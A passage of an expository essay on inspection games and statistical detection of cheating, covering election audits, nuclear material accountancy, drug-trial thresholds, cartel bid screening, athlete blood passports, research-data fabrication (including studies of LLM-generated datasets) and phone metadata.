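where g is what the inspector gains by catching a violation instead of missing it, and e is what a false alarm costs her. If g is ten times e, the false-alarm probability is 5 per cent and the detection probability is 50 per cent, then q is 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

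The inspector can eliminate this remaining 1 per cent by commitment, which means announcing a rule in advance and being bound by it. In Avenhaus's second version of the game, she always verifies, and she announces the probability of a false alarm, α. A higher α means fewer missed violations. The state then compares its average payoff from complying, which false alarms reduce, with its average payoff from violating. She chooses the smallest α at which violating is no better for the state than complying, and in equilibrium the state complies. It is indifferent at exactly that α, but if it were going to violate there, she would announce a slightly higher one.

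The announcement works because it commits the inspector. Without it, she would be tempted to relax once she trusted the state, and the state would know this. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, call the idea the "inspector-leadership principle" and report that various international safeguards systems use it.

The transport company could do the same by committing to check slightly more than 5 per cent of passengers. Dodging would then cost slightly more than €3 on average, and every passenger who cared only about money would buy a ticket. The company would collect €3 from each passenger and spend about €0.06 on checks, leaving €2.94, the same as it made when 2 per cent were dodging. However, the inspectors would then collect no fines. If the treasurer cut their number for that reason, he would break the commitment and passengers would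 start dodging again.

Making the auditor's rule public helped the bookkeeper because the rule had a gap at $1,000. An inspector gains by publishing her rule if it leaves no profitable gap and she keeps the random draw secret.

Commitment helps less when inspections can run out. In Dresher's game, the inspector has fewer inspections than days. Suppose she has one inspection for two days, and a violator gains 1 if he escapes and loses 1 if she catches him. Her best plan is to inspect on the first day with probability one-third and otherwise on the second. A violation on the first day then succeeds two times in three, for an average gain of one-third. If he waits, he can violate safely on the second day whenever she has already used her inspection, which also gains him one-third on average. When both sides choose in secret, he mixes the two plans. *Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel,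 2016) shows that an inspector who commits to the same random schedule can make him comply until her inspections run out, after which the commitment no longer deters him.

### Drawing the sample last

Random sampling is the simplest test that an offender can know in full without being able to evade it. Suppose that he has falsified 5 per cent of a large set of records, and that a check always exposes a false one. The chance that n random draws all miss is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

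1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ.

With 45 draws this is 90 per cent. That holds even if the offender knows the formula, the number of draws and the method of drawing, as long as the inspector draws the sample only after the offender has handed over the records, as the auditor does in her repaired test. The size of the set hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample.

He can still cheat less. If he falsifies 1 per cent of the records, the inspector catches him only 36 per cent of the time with 45 draws, and needs 230 to get back to 90 per cent. If he falsifies one record in a million, she will almost certainly miss it. Sampling therefore protects best where a small fraud is worth nothing to the person who commits it. This is true of elections, because someone who wants to steal one has to change enough votes to reverse the result.

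Election officials use this fact in risk-limiting audits, which the statistician Philip Stark introduced in 2008 and Colorado first carried out statewide in 2017. They compare a random sample of paper ballots with the reported result, and keep drawing ballots until the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner won or they have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that a wrong result will survive the audit.

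Suppose the reported winner leads by 10 percentage points in a race between two candidates. Switching one vote from the loser to the winner changes the gap by two votes, so if the reported winner did not really win, the machines must have misrecorded at least 5 per cent of the ballots. By the sampling formula above, officials who compared 45 random ballots with the machine's record of them would then have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one error. An audit that ordered a full hand count after any error, and stopped after 45 matches, would have a risk limit of 10 per cent.

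Working audits use slightly larger samples so that they can tolerate an occasional harmless error. Some voting systems keep no record that officials can match to a particular ballot. The officials can then only tally the votes on the sampled ballots, much as a pollster would, and this takes far more of them. The standard formulas give these sample sizes for a 10 per cent risk limit:

| Reported lead | Matching ballots to machine records | Tallying sampled ballots only |
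|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 24 | about 120 |
| 10 points | 48 | about 470 |
| 2 points | 240 | about 11,600 |

The middle column assumes that the officials find no errors. The right-hand column assumes that the reported shares are correct, and it gives an average because luck affects how soon the evidence is strong enough. Neither column depends much on how many people voted, as long as that number is much larger than the sample.

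Officials lock the machine records first and then roll ten-sided dice in public to start the random selection, so that nobody knows the draw until the records are final. The audit assumes that the paper record is intact, but not that the machines, their programmers or the people who ran the count were honest. An intact record means that the paper shows what the voters chose, that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots before the audit, and that the list of boxes from which officials draw is complete. Someone who can swap ballots in the storeroom can defeat the audit at any sample size. Still, assuming an intact paper record is a much smaller assumption than general good faith, and officials can check parts of it by inspecting the seals and comparing the number of ballots with the number of people who signed in to vote.

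### Missing plutonium

Nuclear inspectors cannot always count items, because much of the material is in liquids and powders that can only be measured. They use a method called material accountancy. They add the net amount that came in to the opening stock, which gives the stock that should be there, and then subtract the stock they measure. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". It is seldom exactly zero, even when the plant's operator is honest, because of measurement error.

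For a single period, the test is straightforward. If measurement errors give the difference a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and someone has diverted an amount M, the detection probability is

1 − β = Φ(M/σ − z),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z depends on the false-alarm probability (1.645 for 5 per cent). A diversion of one standard deviation has a 26 per cent chance of detection, while one of 3.3 standard deviations has a 95 per cent chance.

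The diverter can choose how to spread the loss over several periods. Suppose that a plant draws up a balance every month, and that the errors in the balances are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1 kilogram. The diverter wants 8 kilograms of plutonium within the year, roughly the amount the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts as enough for one bomb. Taking it all in March would show up in that month's balance, but if he takes two-thirds of a kilogram every month, each balance looks ordinary. Twelve monthly tests with a combined false-alarm probability of 5 per cent detect the monthly thefts about 26 per cent of the time. A single test on the year's total, with the same false-alarm probability, detects them about 75 per cent of the time, because the thefts add up to 8 kilograms while the errors partly cancel, so the total has a standard deviation of only 3.5 kilograms.

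The test on the total is worse than the monthly tests against a clumsy thief, since it still catches the man who took everything in March only 75 per cent of the time. But Avenhaus and Zamir, building on an earlier result of Avenhaus's, show that it is the best test against the best evasion. The total is the same however the thief spreads his thefts, so this test gives him no reason to prefer one plan to another. He also has a plan, which in the example is to take equal amounts each month, against which the inspector can do no better than test the total. Under that plan the likelihood ratio depends only on the sum of the twelve balances, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test between two definite hypotheses beats one based on the likelihood ratio. Neither side can therefore improve on its choice, even if it knows the other's.

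If measurement errors are larger in some months, the diverter does best to take more in those months. In a real plant, the errors are also not independent, because each month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock. Avenhaus and Zamir's result allows for this. These intermediate stocks cancel when the inspector adds up the balances, so the best test ignores them.

Under the deterrence condition, this test's 75 per cent chance of detection deters a state whose gain is less than about three times the sanction. If the inspector knew that the gain was no greater than the sanction, she would need only a 50 per cent chance, and she could raise her threshold until false alarms fell to about 1 per cent.

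Waiting for the yearly total gives a diverter up to a year to make a weapon before anyone notices. The proof assumes that the date of detection does not matter, that the diverter fixes his plan at the start, and that less than the full amount is useless to him. Avenhaus and Zamir also studied a two-period game in which the inspector wants to catch him early and he can abandon the plan if the first balance looks suspicious. Her best strategy may include raising an alarm after the first period, and a higher first balance lowers the second balance needed to set off an alarm. The equations were too complicated to solve exactly, so they worked out examples by computer. These methods cover only material that the plant has declared, since an undeclared site has no balance to check.

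### Applicants with a worthless product

Drug regulators put the burden of proof the other way round. Their null hypothesis is that the drug does not work, so α is the chance that an ineffective drug passes. In 2016 the economist Aleksey Tetenov proposed setting α according to an applicant's costs and profits, and statisticians have since studied how the choice of α affects who applies.

Bates, Jordan and colleagues give a simple example in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022). A trial costs $10 million and passes 5 per cent of worthless drugs and 80 per cent of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is worthless would get back $5 million on average, a loss of $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company would get back $50 million on average, a profit of $40 million. If companies then test twenty worthless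 drugs for every effective one, 56 per cent of the approved drugs will be worthless, although the statistical test has not changed.

A company that knows its product is worthless will therefore not submit it if

α × prize < cost of the trial.

This is the same condition as in the treaty case. The company's gain from escaping detection is the prize minus the cost, and its sanction is the cost. Substituting these into 1/(1 + d/b) gives cost/prize as the highest tolerable chance of passing.

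Bates and colleagues applied the rule to simplified versions of the procedures of the United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA), assuming that a company spends $50 million on trials. When the FDA requires two successful trials, a worthless drug has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing, so applying pays only if approval is worth more than $80 billion. With a single trial at a stricter level, the chance is 1 in 200 and the break-even value is $10 billion. If one success in two trials were enough, the chance would be about 1 in 20 and the break-even value about $1 billion, which many ordinary drugs exceed. Tetenov had concluded that an α of up to 15 per cent would deter worthless applications for an average drug. Bates and colleagues got a stricter answer because they considered unusually cheap trials and unusually profitable drugs, which are the ones a bluffer would choose. Their calculation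 leaves out lawsuits, damage to reputation and insurers' refusal to pay, which all make bluffing less attractive.

Real companies seldom know that a drug is worthless, and this weakens the result considerably. In *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024) worked out how many false approvals a regulator may face from companies that are unsure whether their drugs work. With the $10 million trial and the $100 million prize, their formula implies that a company will still apply if it thinks there is a 93 per cent chance that its drug is worthless. If every applicant were that doubtful and judged the odds correctly, 47 per cent of approved drugs would be worthless. Reducing α to 1 per cent, without losing power to detect effective drugs, would lower this worst case to about 9 per cent. Companies that dislike risk would need to be more confident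 before they applied.

A regulator can also be too strict. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) modelled companies that choose the size of their trials, and found a critical value of α below which nobody submits a product worse than the existing treatment. A lower α keeps out no more bad products, but it discourages companies with effective drugs and small markets. Using rough public data, they found that the usual 5 per cent suits drugs with about the median revenue in their class, while for a cancer drug earning around $5 billion the critical value lies between 10 and 20 per cent. They assume that companies know how good their products are and that the regulator knows the costs and revenues. If companies are unsure how good their products are, as in Shi and colleagues' model, a stricter α still prevents some false approvals.

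A fixed α also has to suit markets of very different sizes, and a company usually knows its market better than the regulator does. Bates and colleagues suggest letting the reward grow with the evidence. The regulator would cap the company's profit at the cost of the trial multiplied by an "e-value", which is any measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the drug is worthless. The likelihood ratio is one example. It divides the probability of a result if the drug works by the probability of that result if the drug is worthless. Averaging over a worthless drug's results multiplies each ratio by its divisor, which leaves probabilities that add up to 1. A company that spends $10 million testing a worthless drug can then expect a licence worth at most $10 million, however large the market. Evidence for an effective drug grows roughly exponentially with the number of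 patients, so the cap need not reduce its maker's profit much. The FDA does not currently cap the profits on the drugs it approves.

An applicant who can stop a trial when he likes can also bluff by checking the results after every patient and stopping as soon as they are good enough. An ordinary 5 per cent test then passes far more than 5 per cent of worthless drugs. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, describe the contracts that remove this advantage. One version pays the applicant the first time his evidence reaches each of several levels. A worthless product has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching a level of 10, and at most a 1 in 50 chance of ever reaching 50. If the applicant has paid $10 million to enter, the regulator can therefore offer $50 million at the first level and a further $250 million at the second.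 When the product is worthless, each payment averages at most $5 million, so the applicant cannot expect to get back more than his $10 million, whenever he chooses to stop.

These results assume that the trial data are genuine, though not that applicants act in good faith. Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025) state in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* that applicants choose whether to take part but cannot alter a test's outcome. They are considering experiments that researchers register in advance or whose data an outsider verifies. An applicant who invents patients, or gives the tester a better product than he will sell, can pass far more often than α allows.

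### Payoffs and sanctions

The most common objection to inspection games is that nobody knows the payoffs. An inspector cannot look up how much a government values a secret weapon the way she can look up a tram fare.

In Avenhaus and Zamir's game, the inspector needs to know the payoffs only to choose the false-alarm probability, provided that timing doesn't matter. Once that probability is fixed, the best test and the best way to spread a diversion do not depend on what either side gains or loses. Without knowing the payoffs, she can still work out the best test for each false-alarm probability, calculate how often it would catch the best evasion, and leave governments to decide how much detection they want. The evidence-based contracts go further, since the regulator does not need to know how much the applicant could earn.

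Where the payoffs do matter, the inspector can err on the side of overestimating the gain from a violation, though this means more checks or more false alarms. This works when the gain is moderate. But if a government values a weapon at ninety-nine times the sanction, she has to catch more than 99 per cent of violations to deter it, which measurement error may make impossible. Payoffs also vary from person to person. For example, a 5 per cent chance of a €60 fine does not deter a passenger who has no money and no fixed address.

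Avenhaus mentions a complaint from officials and political scientists about the assumption that a state might break a treaty it has ratified. He replies that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would gain by cheating.

The objection about sanctions is harder to answer. The treaty formula assumes that every detected violator suffers the sanction. The IAEA can report a state to the United Nations Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto the Council's response. Suppose the gain from cheating equals the sanction, and half of the states caught cheating escape punishment and keep what they gained. Even detecting every violation would then not deter states, because a violator would be as likely to gain as to lose the same amount.

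The drug trial avoids the difficulty because the company pays for the trial before anyone knows the result, so nobody has to be willing to punish it afterwards. A tester has a credible sanction if she can demand such a payment or controls something the observed party needs. She also needs to know how that party could cheat, because otherwise she cannot tell which evasion is best. Election officials and nuclear inspectors know roughly what a cheat must change or remove, but a competition authority looking for cartels in bids has no list of the ways firms could collude.

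## The view that known tests catch some and constrain the rest

Many enforcement bodies use a statistical test to decide whom to investigate. They expect it to catch mostly careless offenders and hope that the others will offend less in order to pass. Competition authorities in Brazil, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom screen bids for signs of collusion, according to *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022), a working paper on how cartels respond to such tests. A suspicious pattern is seldom enough to convict anyone, but it can help an authority obtain a warrant or persuade a cartel member to confess in return for leniency.

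It makes sense to treat a flag only as a lead, because most flagged firms may be honest. Suppose one firm in fifty is cheating, and a test flags every cheat and only 5 per cent of honest firms. Among a thousand firms, it will flag 20 cheats and 49 honest firms, so about seven flags in ten will be false. A flag is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 20, but the odds that a firm was cheating were only 1 to 49 before the test.

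The claim about careless offenders also has some support. *Using statistics to detect potential data fabrication (WCRI 2015)* describes simulations of invented research data in which detection rates ranged from about 25 per cent for some methods of fabrication to 100 per cent for very blatant ones. Real cases are less informative because the known frauds are the ones that somebody caught.

It is harder to show that tests constrain the people they miss. An offender who adapts to a test may be able to offend as much as before, may leave evidence that a different test can find, or may have to give up part of his gain. The outcome has differed among cartels, athletes and people who fabricate data.

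### How a test can help a cartel

In the auctions that Ortner and colleagues model, a buyer such as a city invites sealed bids for a contract. The lowest bidder wins and receives the amount it bid, up to a maximum called the reserve price. Members of a cartel agree to bid high and share the contracts. They cannot sue a member who undercuts the others, so the agreement holds only if each member would lose more in the resulting price war than it would gain by undercutting.

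Sudden price changes are a familiar sign of collusion, because prices jump when a cartel forms and fall when it collapses. But a test for such jumps can strengthen a cartel. Suppose that two firms with no costs compete for a series of contracts, each with a reserve price of $100,000, and that each firm values a dollar from the next contract at only 40 cents from this one. If they share the contracts at the reserve price, each expects $50,000 from the current contract and about $83,000 in all. A firm that bids slightly less earns nearly $100,000 now and nothing afterwards. Each firm therefore earns more by undercutting the other, so the cartel cannot hold together.

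Suppose an authority penalises every firm in an industry where the winning bid has jumped from one level to another, as happens in a price war. If the penalty costs a firm more than about $17,000 in present value, undercutting is no longer profitable and the cartel holds. In the last auction before the test, the firms lower their bids by the largest amount the test allows, so any lower bid will trigger it. The authority thus provides a punishment that the cartel could not inflict by itself. The economists Cyrenne and Harrington had warned of this danger in 1999 and 2004.

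### Safe tests

Ortner and colleagues recommend only safe tests, which an innocent party almost surely passes. They count a firm as innocent, or "competitive", if each of its bids is the most profitable it could make in that auction, given how its rivals are bidding. Such a firm must pass a safe test even if all its rivals belong to a cartel. The test for price jumps isn't safe, because an honest firm may have to lower its bids when a cartel starts a price war.

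A safe test creates no new opportunities for collusion. To use the authority as a threat, the cartel must be able to make a defector fail the test. But a defector can pass without losing money by bidding competitively from then on, whatever the others do. The cartel can therefore punish a defector hardly more than it could without the authority, and a firm that would have undercut the others before still will. The result is exact only in the limit, as the authority collects more data and the false-alarm probability falls towards zero.

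Several well-known screens are unsafe. One flags firms whose bids respond differently from other firms' bids to characteristics such as distance from the site. Two cartel members could arrange for one to raise its bids with distance and the other to lower them, so that a third firm would differ from at least one of them however it bid. An authority can still use such a screen to narrow its search, as long as it investigates only firms that also fail a safe test.

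Failing a safe test is stronger evidence than failing an ordinary screen, because a competitive firm would almost never fail one. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the United States Supreme Court held that conduct merely consistent with collusion is not enough to bring a case. Ortner and colleagues believe that failing a safe test would meet this standard. If they are right, statistical evidence can sometimes support bringing a case as well as provide leads.

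Like the ignorant forecaster, a cartel can pass safe tests, but it has to do so through its bids, which determine how much money it makes.

### Counting near ties

One safe test flags a firm that loses too many auctions by a very small margin. A competitive firm has little reason to do this, because it could turn those losses into wins by bidding slightly less. How many narrow losses it will accept depends on the cost of preparing a bid, since a firm will bid only if its profit on a contract would at least cover that cost. Suppose that preparing a bid costs 2 per cent of the reserve price, and that a narrow loss is one by less than 0.1 per cent. By lowering all its bids by 0.1 per cent of the reserve price, the firm gives up that amount on each contract it wins, but every narrow loss becomes a win worth at least 2 per cent. If it has not already lowered its bids, then

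share of auctions narrowly lost ≤ margin / cost of a bid = 0.1/2 = 5 per cent.

The assumed cost is realistic, since Ortner and colleagues cite estimates for California highway contracts of 2.2 to 3.9 per cent of the expected cost of the work. If the authority flags a firm only when its share of narrow losses exceeds 25 per cent, their formula gives a false-alarm probability of at most about 1 in 3,000 after 400 auctions.

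Two identical firms in a cartel make the most money if both always bid the reserve price and let chance decide who wins, but then every auction is a tie. To pass the test, they have to separate their bids, and since neither can bid above the reserve price, the winning bid must fall below it.

Even a small cut can destroy a cartel whose members are only just patient enough to collude. Suppose the reserve price is 100 and each firm spends 10 preparing a bid, a high figure chosen to keep the numbers round. The cartel then makes 80 per auction. At this level of patience, the highest price the firms can sustain in any auction is 1.25 times the average profit they expect afterwards, with later profits counting for less. That price is exactly 100, so the cartel just holds.

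If separating the bids lowers the expected profit to 79, the firms can sustain a price of only 98.75 in the previous auction. That lowers the average profit they expect from that point on to 78.9, so they can sustain only an even lower price in the auction before that. The shortfall grows by about 11 per cent with each earlier auction. About forty auctions earlier, they cannot sustain a price that covers the cost of bidding, so the cartel never forms.

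Ortner and colleagues prove that collusion unravels in this way when two firms have equal, known costs and their patience falls within a narrow range. More patient firms can keep colluding and accept lower prices in the auctions the authority monitors.

A cartel that keeps operating under a safe test will nearly always pass it. Each member could avoid the penalty by bidding competitively, so it will collude only if its expected gain exceeds its expected penalty. If the penalty is fifty times the most a firm could earn by colluding, the firm's chance of failing the test cannot exceed 2 per cent plus the false-alarm probability. The number of cartels that a safe test flags is therefore a poor guide to how much collusion it prevents.

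### Missing bids in Tsuchiura

Regulators often screen for auctions with unusually close bids, which is much like counting near ties. The Swiss competition authority used one such screen, and another for unusually large winning margins, to open an investigation of construction firms. A cartel that expects a screen for close bids can tell its losing members to place their bids further from the winning bid.

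Ortner and colleagues think this may have happened in Tsuchiura, a city in Japan's Ibaraki prefecture, where two of them had already found evidence of collusion. Their data cover about 400 auctions between May 2007 and October 2009, with a median of five bidders and a median winning bid of about $98,000. They measured the gap between each bid and the lowest rival bid, as a share of the reserve price. Almost no gaps were close to zero, and almost no winning bids were close to the reserve price.

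The absence of close bids is incompatible with competition. A competitive firm that raised all its bids by 1 per cent would expect to lose at least about 1 per cent of its contracts, because otherwise it would already have raised them. If no rival ever bids within 1 per cent of the winner, the firm would lose no contracts. It could have charged almost $1,000 more on a $98,000 contract and still won. A test for missing close bids is safe whatever the authority assumes about the firms' costs and information.

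If the firms kept their bids apart to avoid one screen, they left evidence that another could detect. To pass both screens, a cartel has to produce a plausible number of close bids. Ortner and colleagues do not estimate how much profit this would cost the cartel.

The Tsuchiura study calls its evidence of adaptation suggestive and mentions a rival explanation from related work by Kawai and others. If a cartel uses a mediator to coordinate its bids, close bids can be missing even if no regulator has ever looked for them. Comparing bids from before and after an authority started screening for close ones could help decide between the two explanations, but the study does not do this. Both explanations assume that the firms were colluding.

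Mergers provide more direct evidence of adaptation. Ortner and colleagues cite two studies which found that mergers and acquisitions bunch just below the size at which regulators examine them more closely, like the bookkeeper's invoices for $950.

An authority can also constrain a cartel without identifying it, by changing the auction. In *Scoring and Cartel Discipline in Procurement Auctions*, Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transportation began to include subjective scores in its choice of winner. Winning bids fell significantly, in ways that competition does not explain. Their model suggests that the scores weakened cartel discipline by making it harder for cartels to monitor their members.

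### The blood passport

Some endurance athletes use blood transfusions or inject erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, to increase the oxygen-carrying haemoglobin in their blood. Direct tests can detect some banned substances only for a short time after use, so since 2009 anti-doping organisations have also kept Athlete Biological Passports, records of blood measurements that may reveal the effects of doping.

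The passport's blood module covers haemoglobin concentration, the percentage of young red cells, and a score that combines the two, according to *Comparison between standard hematological parameters and blood doping biomarkers*. A high haemoglobin level with few young cells is suspicious, because the body slows its own production of red cells after a transfusion or a course of EPO.

Each athlete has personal limits, which are based at first on the values found in similar people and then increasingly on the athlete's own samples as they accumulate. Suppose that men's average haemoglobin levels vary around 150 grams per litre with a standard deviation of 10, and that one man's readings vary around his own average with a standard deviation of 5. Before his first sample, the range that should contain 99 per cent of clean readings is 121 to 179. After five readings that average 145, it is 131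 to 159. A reading of 165 would pass at the start but not after those five samples. The real limits are also set at 99 per cent, and experts review the results. But limits based on an athlete's earlier samples are reliable only if he was clean when he gave them.

According to *The Critical Power Model as a Potential Tool for Anti-doping*, testers can use the Athlete Biological Passport to choose athletes for direct tests, or as evidence of doping when no laboratory has found a banned substance. *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* credits the passport with detecting more than 180 rule violations.

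The share of EPO users the passport catches depends heavily on their dose. *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists* reports a trial in which the passport identified 91.3 per cent of the cyclists who had received EPO. Another trial, which started with much larger doses, found suspicious or abnormal values in every subject. The researchers on the cycling trial warn that the passport may do worse in practice, because athletes may take smaller doses and testers do not know when they took them.

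Ashenden and colleagues tried small doses on ten athletes over several weeks. The passport flagged none of them, according to the review *Altitude and Erythropoietin*. Yet small doses increased total haemoglobin in the body by up to 10 per cent, and 5 per cent is enough to improve performance at sea level. Ten athletes are too few to show that the passport never catches such doses. If it caught 26 per cent of users, it would still miss all ten in about one trial in twenty. The researchers also took no samples after the doses ended, when a shortage of young red cells might have revealed doping in some of the athletes.

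In this trial, smaller doses concealed the doping again and still gave the athletes a useful gain. Whether the passport has made real athletes dope less is uncertain. *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* describes its deterrent effect as a "putative" reduction in the scale of doping. The caution is justified because testers cannot measure the doses of athletes they fail to catch.

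Small doses may still leave evidence elsewhere in the blood. *Validation of whole-blood transcriptome signature during microdose recombinant human erythropoietin (rHuEpo) administration* reports that, in a study of 14 trained subjects, the activity of nine genes changed during and after small doses. Exercise also affected one of the nine, so a change in that gene alone would be poor evidence of doping. Testers would need to rule out other innocent causes before using the remaining eight.

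### Invented research data

A cartel has to change its prices to pass a test, and an athlete has to change his blood. A researcher who invents data only has to write down different numbers, so adapting may take him almost no effort. Most statistical tests for fabrication rely on people being bad at imitating chance.

In *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019), Hartgerink and colleagues asked psychologists to invent data and then tried to distinguish the invented data from genuine results. In one study, 39 researchers invented averages and standard deviations for four experiments on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number mentioned in the question. In another, 28 researchers invented individual results for the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's letters and are slower when the word names a different colour. The genuine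 data came from joint projects that had run the anchoring experiments at 36 sites and the Stroop task at 21.

The fabricators knew that someone would run statistical tests on their data, but not which ones. In each study, the three whose fabrications were hardest to detect won extra money. The table gives the chance that a test would rank a randomly chosen fabricated dataset as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

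| What the test examines | Anchoring summaries | Individual Stroop data |
|---|---|---|
| Too many results showing almost no difference | 50–52% | not tried |
| First digits | not tried | 2–55% |
| Last digits | not tried | 38–51% |
| Variation among standard deviations | 83% (best version) | 100% |
| Correlations between measures | not tried | 55–83% |
| Size of the main effect | 73–76% | 98% |

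The digit tests did badly. Under Benford's law, about 30 per cent of the numbers in many natural collections begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 per cent begin with a 9. The law holds for quantities that range over several orders of magnitude, and people's average response times do not vary that much. When Hartgerink and colleagues tested these averages against the law, they flagged all 28 fabricated datasets and all 21 genuine ones. The fabricated averages followed the law more closely than the genuine ones, which is why some of the scores are far below 50 per cent.

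Another test examines last digits, which in precise measurements should be almost equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. Investigators have assumed that people find this pattern hard to imitate, but these researchers imitated it well enough that the test flagged at most two of the 28 fabricated datasets. It also flagged two of the 21 genuine ones.

Fabricators were worse at judging how much results should vary. Standard deviations differ from one group or person to another, but the invented ones in the Stroop study were too similar, which distinguished every fabricated dataset from every genuine one. In the anchoring study, the best version of the test caught nine of the 39 fabricated datasets and flagged no genuine ones. Hartgerink and colleagues added that version after finding that their planned version performed poorly and rested on an unrealistic assumption, so the result needs to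 be confirmed on new data.

The fabricators also exaggerated the size of the effects. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median anchoring effect was 0.89 in the invented data and 0.66 in the genuine data. Only three of the 28 invented Stroop effects fell within the range of the genuine ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance either.

The successful tests depended on having genuine results from the same experiment. Without them, a tester who applied the usual 5 per cent threshold to the variation test would have flagged all the genuine Stroop datasets as well. The tester needs to know the innocent distribution, which is the pattern the data would show if nobody were concealing anything. For a new experiment, there may be no way to know it. Hartgerink and colleagues advise against applying the tests automatically to large numbers of papers.

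Simple adaptations had mixed results. For the eleven anchoring fabricators who used random number generators, the test of effect size ranked the data correctly about 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 80 per cent for the others. In the Stroop study, random number generators made no consistent difference. The groups were small, and the fabricators chose their own methods.

### Datasets made by machine

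Fabricators who know the tests can be much harder to catch. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (2025), Taloni, Coco and colleagues describe using OpenAI's GPT-4o in November 2024 to create twelve datasets for three fictional studies of eye treatments. They ran 304 checks and found 103 signs of fabrication. Some patients' names did not match their sex, some first visits fell on a weekend, and some last digits followed repetitive patterns. They then gave a customised version of the model detailed instructions for avoiding such signs and created twelve more datasets. These showed 14 signs of fabrication, and four of the datasets passed as authentic.

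The experiment measures how much a fabricator gains by knowing the tests. It does not show how the new datasets would fare against checks that the instructions did not cover. Even with the instructions, eight of the twelve datasets had a suspicious feature.

Generating a complete dataset also defeats some older checks without any special effort. One of them, GRIM, tests whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. Twenty people who answer in whole numbers cannot average 3.47, because their answers would have to add up to 69.4. GRIM can expose someone who makes up an average, but a program that generates twenty answers and then averages them will always pass. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), which presents a method for detecting AI-generated tables, notes that GRIM and similar tools were not designed for papers written entirely by a language model.

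In the physical sciences, investigators can also check invented data against the laws of nature and the behaviour of instruments. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon H_N*, compared real measurements of a short circuit with data generated by scripts written by a language model. Separate measurement errors made the real data deviate from Ohm's law by several thousandths of an ohm. The generated data deviated only by about the size of a computer's rounding errors, which suggests that the scripts had calculated one quantity from the others.

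Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models cannot produce valid data for experiments that differ too much from those in their training material. Evidence from a single circuit cannot support such a broad claim. A fabricator who knew of this flaw could also ask for separate errors in each quantity. *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI* (2026) describes how users can refine generated measurements with further requests, such as asking for realistic noise. It predicts a race between new methods of fabrication and detection.

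Expert judgement may not help much. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* cites a survey in which 250 scientists tried to tell real microscope images from AI-generated ones, and experts were right only 40 to 51 per cent of the time. The article recommends checking the raw data behind published results.

Asking for more data seems to expose more fabrication. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined individual patients' data from 153 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020, and judged that 44 per cent contained false data. A test applied to 5,087 trials, using only summaries of patients' characteristics at the start of each trial, flagged about 1.6 per cent of those that journals had not retracted. The comparison is rough because the trials were different and the first figure depends on the editors'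 judgement.

A careless fabricator has to do a good deal of work to meet a request for raw data, but much less if a machine can generate the individual records. He can still keep all of his gain, because a more detailed dataset can support the same false conclusion. To constrain him further, an investigator needs evidence that the fabricator cannot write himself, such as a hospital's own records of the patients he claims to have treated.

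## Hiding content and hiding behaviour

How much an observed party can hide depends a good deal on what it wants to hide. Encryption hides what a message says, and steganography hides that there is a message at all. Encryption works extremely well, and steganography can be perfect under the right conditions. Conduct, such as smuggling or price-fixing, is usually harder to hide because it has to change something in the world to be worth doing. A cartel, for example, makes no money unless it raises prices. A researcher who invents data is less constrained, because he can write down any numbers he likes.

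### What encryption leaves visible

A well-encrypted message looks like random digits to anyone without the key. An eavesdropper can still see its metadata, such as who sent it, who received it, when, and how long it is. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* explains that the metadata of a phone call include the two numbers and the time and length of the call, and that people generally regard them as less private than the conversation.

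Sometimes an opponent only needs to know that encrypted traffic exists. Anderson and Petitcolas mention a British police force that worried about criminals listening to its radios. It found that encryption was not enough, because criminals noticed encrypted signals nearby and reacted to them.

*Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell, 2016) examines how much an outsider can learn from phone records alone. The researchers recruited 823 volunteers, who installed an app that passed on their phone logs and some information from their Facebook profiles. The logs covered about 250,000 calls and 1.2 million text messages. To test whether a phone number on its own is anonymous, the researchers looked up 250 randomly chosen numbers in public and cheap commercial sources, and identified the person or business behind 82 per cent of them.

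Once phone numbers are matched to names, the pattern of calls can reveal a great deal. MindBlog (2016) lists inferences the researchers could make, including a relapse of multiple sclerosis, an irregular heartbeat, a plan to grow marijuana and an abortion. These individual cases do not show how often such inferences would be right. In a passage that Boing Boing (2016) reprinted, the researchers call their dataset small and unrepresentative, and say that Facebook profiles gave them only a limited way to check their conclusions. They also describe their automated methods as fairly rudimentary, so a government with better records could probably learn more.

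Phone records also expose people who are not under suspicion. An American intelligence analyst could start from one number, take everyone it had been in contact with (one "hop"), then all of their contacts, and so on. If each person had contact with a hundred others, two hops could reach 10,000 people and three hops a million. According to Stanford News (2016), the government cut the limit from three hops to two to include fewer people.

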